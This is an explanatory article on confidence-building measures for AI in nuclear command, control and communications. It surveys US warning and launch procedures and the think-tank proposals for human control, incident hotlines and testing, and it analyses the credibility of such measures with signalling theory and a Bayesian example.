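# Transparency and confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces

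## Nuclear warning and command, automation, and confidence-building measures

Nuclear-armed states use computers to help detect missile attacks and to carry orders to their weapons, and they keep most of the details secret. Transparency and confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces are steps, short of a binding and verified treaty, that these states could take to show one another which tasks they have automated and which they have kept for people. The general idea dates from the Cold War, when governments began to announce their military exercises and set up direct lines for crises, but applying it to software is new.

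### The chain from detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in US NC3, which the armed services added piecemeal from the 1950s on. The "always/never" rule governs all of them: the weapons must always be ready to fire when the president orders it, and must never fire otherwise. These two requirements are in tension because a check that guards against a mistaken launch can also delay a real order.

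The United States has published enough about its own warning and command chain for outsiders to follow an alarm through it step by step. If Russia launched missiles, satellites with infrared sensors would detect the heat of their engines within minutes, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track them in mid-flight. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains, in its account of a Cold War launch centre, that coastal radars watch for missiles from submarines. Early warning consists of these satellites and radars and the analysis used to judge whether a launch is an attack.

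The next stage is assessment, for which Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe three checks in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required of the Pentagon. Human analysts interpret the data and weigh how plausible an attack is given the current international situation. Two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both confirm the event. Officers then hold a conference to pool any independent information they have. Many conferences never involve the president, and some end when the participants recognise that the warning is false.

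If the threat survives all this, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. They describe the incoming attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, explains the options. The decision belongs to the president alone. Nobody has to second it, and nobody can call it back if the alarm later proves false, as Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

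The president must then prove that the order is genuine. According to Business Insider's *Here's how easy it is for the US president to launch a nuclear weapon*, the president hears a challenge, usually two letters of the phonetic alphabet, and answers from a laminated card. The Pentagon broadcasts an encoded message, about as long as a tweet, that contains the war plan and launch codes. Crews in silos and submarines compare its authentication codes with those in their safes before they act. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes much the same steps for an older missile, the now-retired Minuteman II.

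Precise timings come mostly from outside the government. Chambers and colleagues say only "a limited number of minutes" when time is shortest. Lewis gives more exact timings, as does *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an explainer for general readers.

| Stage | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | Lewis |
| Detection by satellite | Within minutes of liftoff | Cortino and Murphy |
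| Assessment | No separate figure; with the time reserved for launching, it takes up nearly all of the 30 minutes | Lewis |
| Briefing the president | Possibly under a minute | *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* |
| Decision | 2–3 minutes at best, or fewer than 10 | Lewis; *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* |
| Transmitting the order | Minutes | Lewis |
| Launch from a silo | Under 5 minutes (Minuteman II) | National Museum of the U.S. Air Force |
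| Launch from a submarine | About 15 minutes after the order | Business Insider |

The two estimates of decision time differ by roughly a factor of three, and neither is a measurement. Both assume launch on warning, which means launching after sensors detect the attacking missiles but before they arrive. (American officials tend to call this "launch under attack".) Its purpose is to save missiles in silos, which cannot be moved. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* treats that reason as obsolete, because most American nuclear weapons are now on submarines that such an attack cannot reach. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option, arguing that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the silos has less reason to try. Yet they too report that American policy is not to rely on it, and they expect strong pressure to launch early only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed. In other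 crises a president might have hours or days. The often-cited few minutes are therefore a worst case, but the system has to be able to meet it.

Other countries' command chains differ. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's as similar to the American one in age and size, and China's as simpler, with less old hardware, so that China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan each place authority in a council under the prime minister and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. The American timings do not apply to any of these countries, least of all to India and Pakistan, which are neighbours and whose missiles have only a short distance to fly.

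### Existing automation and the arrival of AI

Automation in this chain is decades old. Saltini and colleagues list four functions that software already performs in the United States. It merges raw sensor data and characterises the threat, tracks which forces are ready, sets out options and their consequences at the command centres, and composes the authenticated launch message once a person has decided. The first alert also goes out automatically when the data cross a preset threshold, provided that two independent sensor systems agree.

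Much of this software follows rules that people wrote. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that missile warning relies on rule-based programs whose results human operators validate. Security planners have historically favoured systems whose reasoning they can inspect and predict. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, can recognise subtler patterns, but its behaviour is harder to predict in unfamiliar situations. The question about a rival is therefore now which kind of software it uses and for what, rather than whether it uses any.

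Data fusion is the furthest along. The Pathfinder system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which operators previously had to consult separately. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

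In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks during warning assessment. The human operator still judges the remaining tracks.

Decision support means software that filters, summarises or recommends but does not itself order an action. Chambers and colleagues found that in 2019 a president in the most hurried kind of crisis would probably have learned of the attack by voice or video call, without visual models like those that help presidents follow a hurricane. The Air Force was developing a display tool at the time. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, wanted to cut the time needed to answer a president's request for options from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes.

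Cotton's remark appears in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a report on a symposium where another general, Ty Neuman, proposed using AI to route communications. Neuman said that signals will travel along a hundred paths at once, some of them compromised, and that a machine will have to choose the fastest and safest path for an order from the president to a weapon because no human operator will be able to identify it.

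Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes to the time for a decision, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. They suggest that reducing false alarms may be a better use of effort. More time can be saved later in the process, in planning and in choosing among options.

American officials have become quite open about their general plans for AI in nuclear command and control. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly. By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions, and Cotton called AI central to the modernisation of NC3. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising command and control and integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers.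 Correll added that decisions taken now would serve for 50 to 70 years (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*).

The same officials promise a human in the loop. Strictly, the phrase means that a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it, whereas a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person steps in. At the 2025 symposium, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara gave a narrow version of the promise, that the president will always decide whether to use the weapon. STRATCOM's version from the same year is much broader and covers every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use.

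It is hard to see how the wide version could be literally true. Software already merges the sensor data and raises the first alert without anyone's approval, and those are surely actions critical to informing the president. If a program picks the route for a launch order because no operator can, an operator's approval of that route would not mean much. STRATCOM may well mean something sensible, such as human review at certain points, but a foreign reader cannot tell from the phrase which points. In its contribution to a United Nations report on autonomous weapons in 2024, the US government itself argued that "human in the loop" obscures how little people already do in many systems in common use. Cortino and Murphy add that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to the principle.

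### Why a rival's automation matters

An error in one state's warning system can kill people in another, so every nuclear power has a stake in the reliability of its rivals' systems. American warning systems reported nonexistent attacks in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet system did so in 1983. Chambers and colleagues nevertheless rate the chance of a massive American launch against no real threat as extremely low, partly because people identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Agahi worries that AI may detect a launch very well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. Human analysts supply that context. A government that cannot tell whether its rival still employs such analysts and gives them time to question a warning cannot know whether this safeguard is still in place.

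A rival's automation can also be frightening because it works. Neuman told the symposium that without AI "we're going to lose", and there is no reason to think only Americans reason this way. American plans might frighten North Korea, for example. Chambers and colleagues write openly about striking an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them, and about the short period before mobile launchers leave their garrisons and become harder to hit. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help continuously update and re-rank targets as intelligence arrives. A state that puts the two together has a motive to disperse its missiles early, let junior commanders fire them, or automate its own response. It need only believe that the opponent is faster, even if the opponent's software does not work.

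Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. Saltini and colleagues, sympathetic analysts at an American think tank, acknowledge that so much of NC3 is classified that they had to rely on inference. For example, BAE Systems is developing a data link for the US Navy. The company's description does not mention AI, but they infer from official statements and the system's purpose that the next version will probably include it. They may be right, but they are still guessing about a comparatively open country. A planner in a hostile country has less information and more to lose by underestimating the use of AI. Satellites that can count silos cannot show what software a command post runs. Most American NC3 systems also carry conventional military traffic, so an outsider who learned that AI manages a shared network would still not know whether it affects nuclear orders, and the cautious assumption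 is that it does.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step that makes a rival's intentions or activities easier to understand without limiting its weapons. As Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. The United States and the Soviet Union had already taken such steps, agreeing on a direct link between their leaders in 1963 and on rules to prevent incidents between their navies in 1972.

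Arms limits restrict weapons themselves, whereas confidence-building measures leave arsenals as they were. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The distinction is not quite exact, because Puscas also counts "constraint measures" as confidence-building measures. One example is the Vienna Document of 1999, which limits the number of very large military exercises in Europe. Constraint measures restrict military activities rather than weapons, and states in multilateral talks have promoted them less often than measures of openness.

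Verification, a separate matter, means checking whether a state's account is true. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 included it, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections, but many other confidence-building measures rely on the word of the state that makes them. In 2013 a group of government experts on outer space listed questions for testing any proposed measure, including who should carry it out and who will be able to confirm that it has happened. Other states can easily confirm notice of a missile test because their sensors can watch the launch. They could not confirm a promise that an officer reviews every computer-generated alert without access that no nuclear power is likely to offer.

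Voluntary confidence-building measures can carry political weight. Puscas observes that states that abruptly abandoned long-standing voluntary practices drew stern political reactions. Governments disagree about where such measures should lead. In talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states have insisted that the measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others treat them as a goal in their own right. The United Kingdom has argued that even a treaty would need such measures to put it into operation.

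For nuclear warning and command, the main types are these:

- A declaration is a public statement of policy, such as the agreement of Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In an exchange of information, governments give one another material that they would not otherwise share, for instance their doctrine on automation or their definitions of technical terms.
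- A notification tells other states about an event that they might misread, before a missile test or soon after an accident.
- A hotline gives leaders or commanders a dedicated link on which to ask, in a crisis, what is going on.
- Dialogues bring officials, officers or technical experts together to explain how their side thinks and to hear what worries the other.
- A state shares review findings when it tells others what it learned from examining its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

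## What has been proposed, and how experts rate the proposals

Most of the measures now under discussion appeared in *AI and International Stability*, a January 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The paper drew on workshops in Washington, Oxford and Stanford. It covers military AI in general, from drones in disputed waters to software testing, and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each measure.

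Two of the measures Horowitz and Scharre propose concern nuclear forces directly. Nuclear powers would agree that people control every launch decision, which would exclude any automated system that could order or enable nuclear retaliation with little or no human decision once set conditions were met. They would also keep a crew aboard every submarine, aircraft or launch vehicle that carries nuclear weapons and can return to base. Horowitz and Scharre think a rival who cheated on the promise about launch decisions would do little harm, since most states would sign only if they already worked that way. That is probably right, but it means the agreement would seldom change anyone's forces. Its value would lie in reassuring rivals, who would have to take the signatory's word.

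### The study for the State Department

The fullest list of proposals comes from a study that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran for the State Department's arms control bureau. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise with scientists, engineers, policymakers and academics.

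In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over successive rounds, they considered whether to bring AI into the command system, how to respond to an adversary's AI, and how to assess software that merged sensor data, recommended decisions or helped choose targets. In one round, an adversary attacked the decision software. The players trusted human advisers more than machines, and they worried that adversaries would skip testing in the rush to deploy systems. Some would keep a system they doubted switched on during the crisis to see how well it performed, but would not act on its output.

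The participants proposed confidence-building measures during the exercise and the discussions, and Wehsener and colleagues sorted them into four groups. An appendix then places versions of each measure on a scale that runs from less effort and less international collaboration to more of both. There are twelve scales. ("Poisoned" data are data that an attacker has corrupted in order to mislead software.)

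| Group | Measure | Least effort | Most effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Stating where AI is and is not used in NC3 or delivery systems | A general says the United States would have no AI "dead hand" | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| Limits on use | Keeping AI systems out of contested areas | An official rules out AI decision support in a disputed territory | States limit deployments during conflict |
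| Safety and responsible use | Testing and assurance standards | An official commits the United States to internal standards | States agree on standards, with inspections |
| Safety and responsible use | Defining responsible use | The Pentagon's AI office explains its understanding | States sign a set of principles |
| Safety and responsible use | Norms for people working with AI | An official promises a human in the loop for launch-related AI | An agreement requires one in certain NC3 systems |
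| Safety and responsible use | Protection against poisoned data | A department works with private firms | States agree on security standards |
| Crisis communication | Channels | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | The US president uses a hotline shared with Russia and China |
| Crisis communication | Emergency teams for AI incidents | One agency sets up a team | National teams work together in a crisis |
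| Crisis communication | Attributing cyberattacks on AI | An official names a culprit | An international forensic body investigates |
| Education and sharing | Private-sector contacts | Researchers from two allied countries talk informally | The UN sets up a working group |
| Education and sharing | Educating officials | A department holds briefings | Officials and researchers from many states meet regularly |
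| Education and sharing | Sharing doctrine | An official explains how AI affects strategic stability | States exchange shared definitions |

These scales mostly order the diplomatic forms a measure could take. Seven of them offer almost the same intermediate steps, such as a national declaration, a bilateral commitment or a UN working group. The scales do not rank the twelve measures against one another, score their feasibility or estimate their effect.

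Putting effort and collaboration on a single scale also obscures the difference between them. A state can easily join many others in a vague declaration. It would need no partner to give a frank account of the software in its own warning centre, but its generals might be very hard to persuade. That account would reveal much more than an exchange of definitions, which is the top of the doctrine scale. Testing is the only area where the hard end of the scale clearly involves opening anything to outsiders, because the agreement there includes inspections.

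### Doctrine and definitions

Later proposals build on much the same measures and develop some of them in more detail. The most straightforward design for exchanges of doctrine comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose that each nuclear-armed state issue a national declaration that outlines its strategy for integrating AI and commits it to safe use in the nuclear domain. They suggest that the UN Security Council could then endorse the commitments, and they expect this openness to reduce misperception and make it easier for states to share safety practices later.

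A similar idea emerged from talks among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States between January 2022 and December 2024. The participants, who included military officials and AI specialists, met at four roundtables, and the organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group of Mumbai, proposes that all five countries publish their nuclear doctrines, including the place of AI in command systems. Senior military leaders would meet every two years to discuss their concerns, a rare case of a proposal with a fixed interval. Technical staff would meet periodically to review whether each side was keeping its commitments. Neither the framework nor the SIPRI report sets a schedule for updating the published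 texts, which is a real omission because software changes often.

Governments would also need to agree on what their terms mean. Su and colleagues point out that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American term covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. Chinese and American statements about AI in NC3 could therefore both be true but cover different things. The Future of Life Institute therefore proposes adding AI terms to the nuclear glossary that the five governments have already written. Usage can also differ within one country. In Wehsener and colleagues' exercise, AI researchers used "explainability" for a technical property of a model, while policymakers used it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion.

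Under the five-power framework, the published doctrine would describe policy but would not disclose the software. The institute concedes that demanding transparency about algorithms among rivals may be "utopian", and it leaves that goal to the distant future. The framework also lists as an obstacle to agreement that none of the five powers is clear internally about how it might bring AI into nuclear command. A government that has yet to decide this cannot publish much, even if it is willing.

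*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, calls for military officials of nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their precautions, with independent audits. Of the measures proposed, this would come closest to giving rivals the information they want. But intelligence services work to obtain the same kind of information, so a defence ministry would probably refuse to disclose it.

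### Principles for human control

In the Chicago declaration of 2025, an assembly of Nobel laureates proposed ways to keep people in control and preserve time for decisions in a nuclear crisis. On 16 July 2026, an assembly in Rome with more than 200 participants adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, which called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also called for nearer-term steps such as better crisis communications and fail-safe reviews.

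Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), treats the treaty as a serious proposal but expects it to take years. In the meantime, Gryazin suggests, states could begin by voluntarily exchanging their national principles for human control. At a minimum, these principles must ensure that decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

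The Future of Life Institute prefers a joint declaration by the five leaders that covers decision support and communications as well as launch. Officials could draft it within the P5 process, the five countries' irregular nuclear talks, or the leaders could issue a short statement first and have officials add the detail. The preparatory talks may be as useful as the text, since each government would tell the others what assurances it could give and what it feared from their systems.

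The value of such principles depends on which part of the chain they cover. Shanahan (2026), whose "dead hand" remark is at the easy end of the first scale above, now argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most serious risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, rather than from AI with authority to launch. If so, a promise confined to launch addresses the part of the problem least in doubt, and Gryazin's conditions are the better start, though they are harder to check.

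### Exercises and incidents

Gryazin also proposes that states give advance notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, on the model of the Vienna Document. Other participants would then be less likely to mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. Gryazin doesn't specify how far ahead states must give notice or how large an exercise must be to require it. Without a minimum size, the requirement might soon cover almost every large exercise, as drones become ordinary equipment.

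Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a similar measure in their CNAS paper, sharing information about deployments of autonomous systems to disputed areas. They also suggested using paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is. They reason that outsiders cannot read a vehicle's software but can tell from its behaviour whether it keeps to agreed rules. This argument is good for ships and drones but fails for a command post, which has no outward behaviour to watch.

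Notice of exercises would also not cover AI that works without autonomous vehicles. Su and colleagues cite an Australian, British and American trial of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Such software could be more alarming than drones to a state that relies on hidden submarines for retaliation. Su and colleagues suggest that states agree on procedures for such provocative activities, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972 for encounters at sea.

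For AI incidents, the usual proposal is a dedicated line of communication. The Future of Life Institute proposes giving the five powers a way to contact each other quickly when an AI system in nuclear command malfunctions, or "in case of any doubt". It leaves open whether to build a new link or adapt an existing one. Su and colleagues suggest bilateral hotlines and single out India and Pakistan. Gryazin wants governments to test the lines regularly. In one version in the study for the State Department, AI incidents would also be handled by national computer emergency teams, some of which already have ties across borders.

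The main benefit of a US-China channel for AI incidents would be a quick way to rule out an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports on a proposal for cases such as an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing minutes to work out whether the other government is responsible. The two governments already agreed in September 2026 to form a channel for incidents involving what the White House calls "super intelligence", according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

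A channel for reporting malfunctions helps most if the state with the faulty system notices the fault. But a program that misidentifies a research rocket as a missile may give its operators no sign of the error, so the other side may have to call first. The provision for "any doubt" is therefore more important than it seems, because it lets a government ask about a rival's system as well as report a failure in its own.

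### Testing practices

Several proposals would have states explain how they test military AI. Horowitz and Scharre offer the most cautious version, in which a government publishes its testing process but not the results or technical details. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own. The drawback Horowitz and Scharre see is that a rival who learned to test well would field more reliable AI, and so a stronger force. That seems acceptable in nuclear warning, where each side depends on the other's reliability, but less clearly so for software that finds targets.

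Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise saw the same tension. The engineers among them thought states could agree on standards and benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. Some participants mentioned zero-knowledge reviews, which use cryptography to prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. The Future of Life Institute goes further and proposes common testing protocols with international agreement on performance.

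However, a performance standard for missile warning would be hard to apply because no country has a large set of data from real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a detector. Both the CNAS and SIPRI papers note this shortage in discussing the reliability of AI. A state would have to test its detector on simulated attacks, and a rival would have to trust the simulation too.

### What recurs

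Few of the proposals spell out what a state would have to reveal, so the right-hand column below is an inference from each design.

| Measure | Proposed by | What a state would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge or principles on human control | CNAS; Wehsener and colleagues; Su and colleagues; Future of Life Institute; European Leadership Network | A policy |
| Channel for AI incidents | The same five | That a system has failed or is under suspicion, when it happens |
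| Shared testing practices | CNAS; Wehsener and colleagues; Su and colleagues; Future of Life Institute | Procedures and standards; results too, if inspectors come |
| Limits on autonomous or uncrewed nuclear platforms | The same four | Whether it has such platforms |
| Published or exchanged doctrine on AI | Wehsener and colleagues; Su and colleagues; Future of Life Institute | What it uses AI for in its nuclear forces, in general terms |
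| Shared definitions | Wehsener and colleagues; Future of Life Institute | Almost nothing |
| Notice of exercises with autonomous systems | European Leadership Network | Time, place and the presence of such systems |
| Markings on autonomous vehicles | CNAS | How autonomous each vehicle is |
| International body to attribute cyberattacks on AI | Wehsener and colleagues | Technical records from the system under attack |
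| Regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations | Arms Control Association | The tools in use and the precautions |

A pledge and an incident channel, the two measures on all five of the longer lists, require little of governments in ordinary times. Most governments are happy to advertise the policy they would be pledging, and they would disclose nothing through an incident channel until something went wrong. Only one proposal calls for regular reports on actual tools.

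Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists share people and sources. The five documents that include the incident channel therefore do not represent five independent opinions. Su and colleagues cite Wehsener and colleagues for limits on AI in certain weapons and for the training of officials, and SIPRI co-author Lora Saalman reviewed the CNAS paper before publication.

### What expert judgement can establish

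People who have worked in or near a nuclear establishment can judge which requests it would refuse outright and which it might discuss, but they know their own side best. Wehsener and colleagues regret that Russia and China had largely stayed away from talks about the risks of new technology to deterrence. Only the framework that drew on experts from all five powers defers transparency to the distant future. That may reflect who took part, although the two organisations wrote the text themselves and readers cannot tell which participants backed which item.

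Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz was directing when the CNAS paper appeared, has since launched a project to look for measures that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, but the centre thinks that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI questions.

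The paper also answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. The paper replies that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. The second objection concerns private companies. The paper replies that commercial AI has brought partly public standards and testing practices, which governments can refer to more easily than to secret programmes. The second reply is more persuasive than the first, because armed forces may take years to adopt a system and still update its software every few months.

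None of this can show what a measure would do in a crisis. The State Department exercise varied what the AI did from round to round, but not whether the players had a hotline or a rival's declaration. Wehsener and colleagues add that decision-makers without technical training would probably have produced very different results, and a real crisis is likely to involve such people. In the exercise, some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development, and there was also a willingness to keep the systems running during the crisis. An adversary who was told this and then discovered that the systems were in use would have little reason to believe the next message.

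Past agreements are a better guide to effects, but their record is hard to interpret. Horowitz and Scharre note that the United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, and that the incidents continued. Both governments must have thought those agreements feasible. Nobody knows whether there would have been more incidents without them.

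## Signalling theory: when a state can believe what a rival says about its command system

The record of past agreements rarely shows whether they worked, so it helps to ask what an agreement would need in order to work. Signalling theory, which economists developed in the 1970s and international relations scholars later borrowed, addresses situations where one party knows something that another wants to know, and the first may have a reason to lie. Here, a government knows whether people still make its launch decisions, and its rival does not.

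A government that had handed part of the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine would have good reason to deny it, because the truth would alarm its enemies and might show them what to attack. Its rival should therefore expect a denial whether or not the denial is true. The claim "Humans make the decision" is an example of cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false.

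A costly signal is an act that would be harder or more expensive for a state with something to hide than for an honest one. The name is slightly misleading, because the information comes from that difference rather than from the expense itself. If both kinds of state would be willing to spend a billion dollars on something, an observer can't use the spending to tell them apart.

### Why expense alone does not reassure

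In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) built a formal model of mistrust and found that trustworthy states can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A step therefore reassures only if it is risky enough that a state with something to hide would be less willing to take it, but not so risky that a well-meaning state would also hold back.

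Scholars disagree about whether there is usually a step between these extremes. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the dispute, offensive realists think states must always assume the worst about each other, so that even two harmless states end up competing. Their opponents think harmless states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is still safe to send.

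The kind of cost a state incurs to send a signal matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these costs into four categories, according to when the state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same categories to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | CSET's examples for AI |
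|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements; votes in international bodies |
| Reducible | Now | It can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

Most research on these costs concerns threats, where a state wants to prove that it will fight. Reassurance is harder in one respect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. It explains that an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being left in peace while it builds its lead, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Installment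 costs fail as signals for the same reason.

By this reasoning, a large testing centre for military AI is a poor signal of human control, because a state that planned to automate its launch decisions would want one too. But such a state has less to gain from deceiving its rivals than the aggressor in Patell and Guest's argument, because automating launch decisions would not let it dominate them. A signal that requires only a moderate sacrifice may therefore be more convincing here than in their argument.

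A better candidate for a credible signal would be an invitation to foreign officers to watch a warning exercise from the first alert to the point where someone must decide. An honest state would only have to show its normal procedure, while a state that had automated the decision would have to invent one, train crews to perform it, and trust all of them to keep quiet.

### An illustrative calculation

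Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose an observer is 70% sure that a rival keeps humans in the launch decision. A state that does so is labelled "honest" here, and one that has let a machine take over is labelled "automated". There is a 95% chance that an honest state declares that humans decide, and an 80% chance that an automated state declares the same.

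Imagine 1,000 such rivals, of which 700 are honest and 300 automated. The declaration comes from 665 of the honest states and 240 of the automated ones, so the chance that a state which makes it is honest is

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 73%.

Suppose the rival does something more demanding, such as holding the exercise for foreign officers, which 60% of honest states and 20% of automated ones would do. That gives 420 honest states and 60 automated ones, so confidence rises to about 88%.

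| What the rival does | Honest states that do so | Automated states that do so | Observer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the declaration | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Makes no declaration | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| Takes the demanding step | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Declines the demanding step | 40% | 80% | 54% |

The declaration adds only three percentage points because most liars make it too. Repeating it is unlikely to help much, since a government willing to lie once will presumably repeat the lie. An observer who treated ten identical declarations as independent evidence would end up 93% sure, which is far too confident. But silence would be quite damaging in this example, so a state may have to make a declaration that nobody finds very convincing.

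The demanding step is much more informative, so declining it damages a state's credibility. The observer's confidence falls by 16 points, although 280 of the 520 states that decline are honest. Evidence that could raise the observer's confidence must also be able to lower it, and the average across all 1,000 rivals stays at 70%. Anyone who proposes a revealing measure is therefore also proposing more suspicion of states that refuse it, including those with innocent reasons such as a small arsenal or a policy of deliberate ambiguity.

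The observer can make allowances for states that refuse the step to protect their secrets, but this also makes taking the step weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose the observer learns that honest states of a certain kind guard their secrets so closely that only 25% of them would take the step. A refusal from such a state would then lower confidence only to 69%, but taking the step would raise it only to 74%, since the observer now thinks honest states are hardly more likely than automated ones to take it.

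The Iraq War shows that an observer can badly misread a state's refusal to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down his regime. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be obstructing inspections to protect Saddam, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq did intend to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but the officials were wrong about what it was hiding.

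### What the calculation leaves open

Under Bayes' rule, a step reassures an observer only if honest states are more likely than automated ones to take it. The rule does not supply those probabilities, and they are hard to estimate because nobody has a list of states that secretly automated their launch decisions. The result is sensitive to them. If 40% of automated states would stage the exercise, instead of 20%, it would raise confidence to 78% rather than 88%. With the original 20% figure, an observer who began only 30% sure that the rival was honest would reach 56% after the exercise and 34% after the declaration.

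Quek tested experimentally how credible people found each kind of signal when it cost nothing, a little or a lot. Low costs increased credibility only if they were reducible. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs had to be high to make a difference. If this carries over to nuclear command, governments that choose low-cost measures may gain nothing from most of them. That is far from certain, because Quek's categories come from research on threats and no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear rivalry. Yoder and Haynes, who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states.

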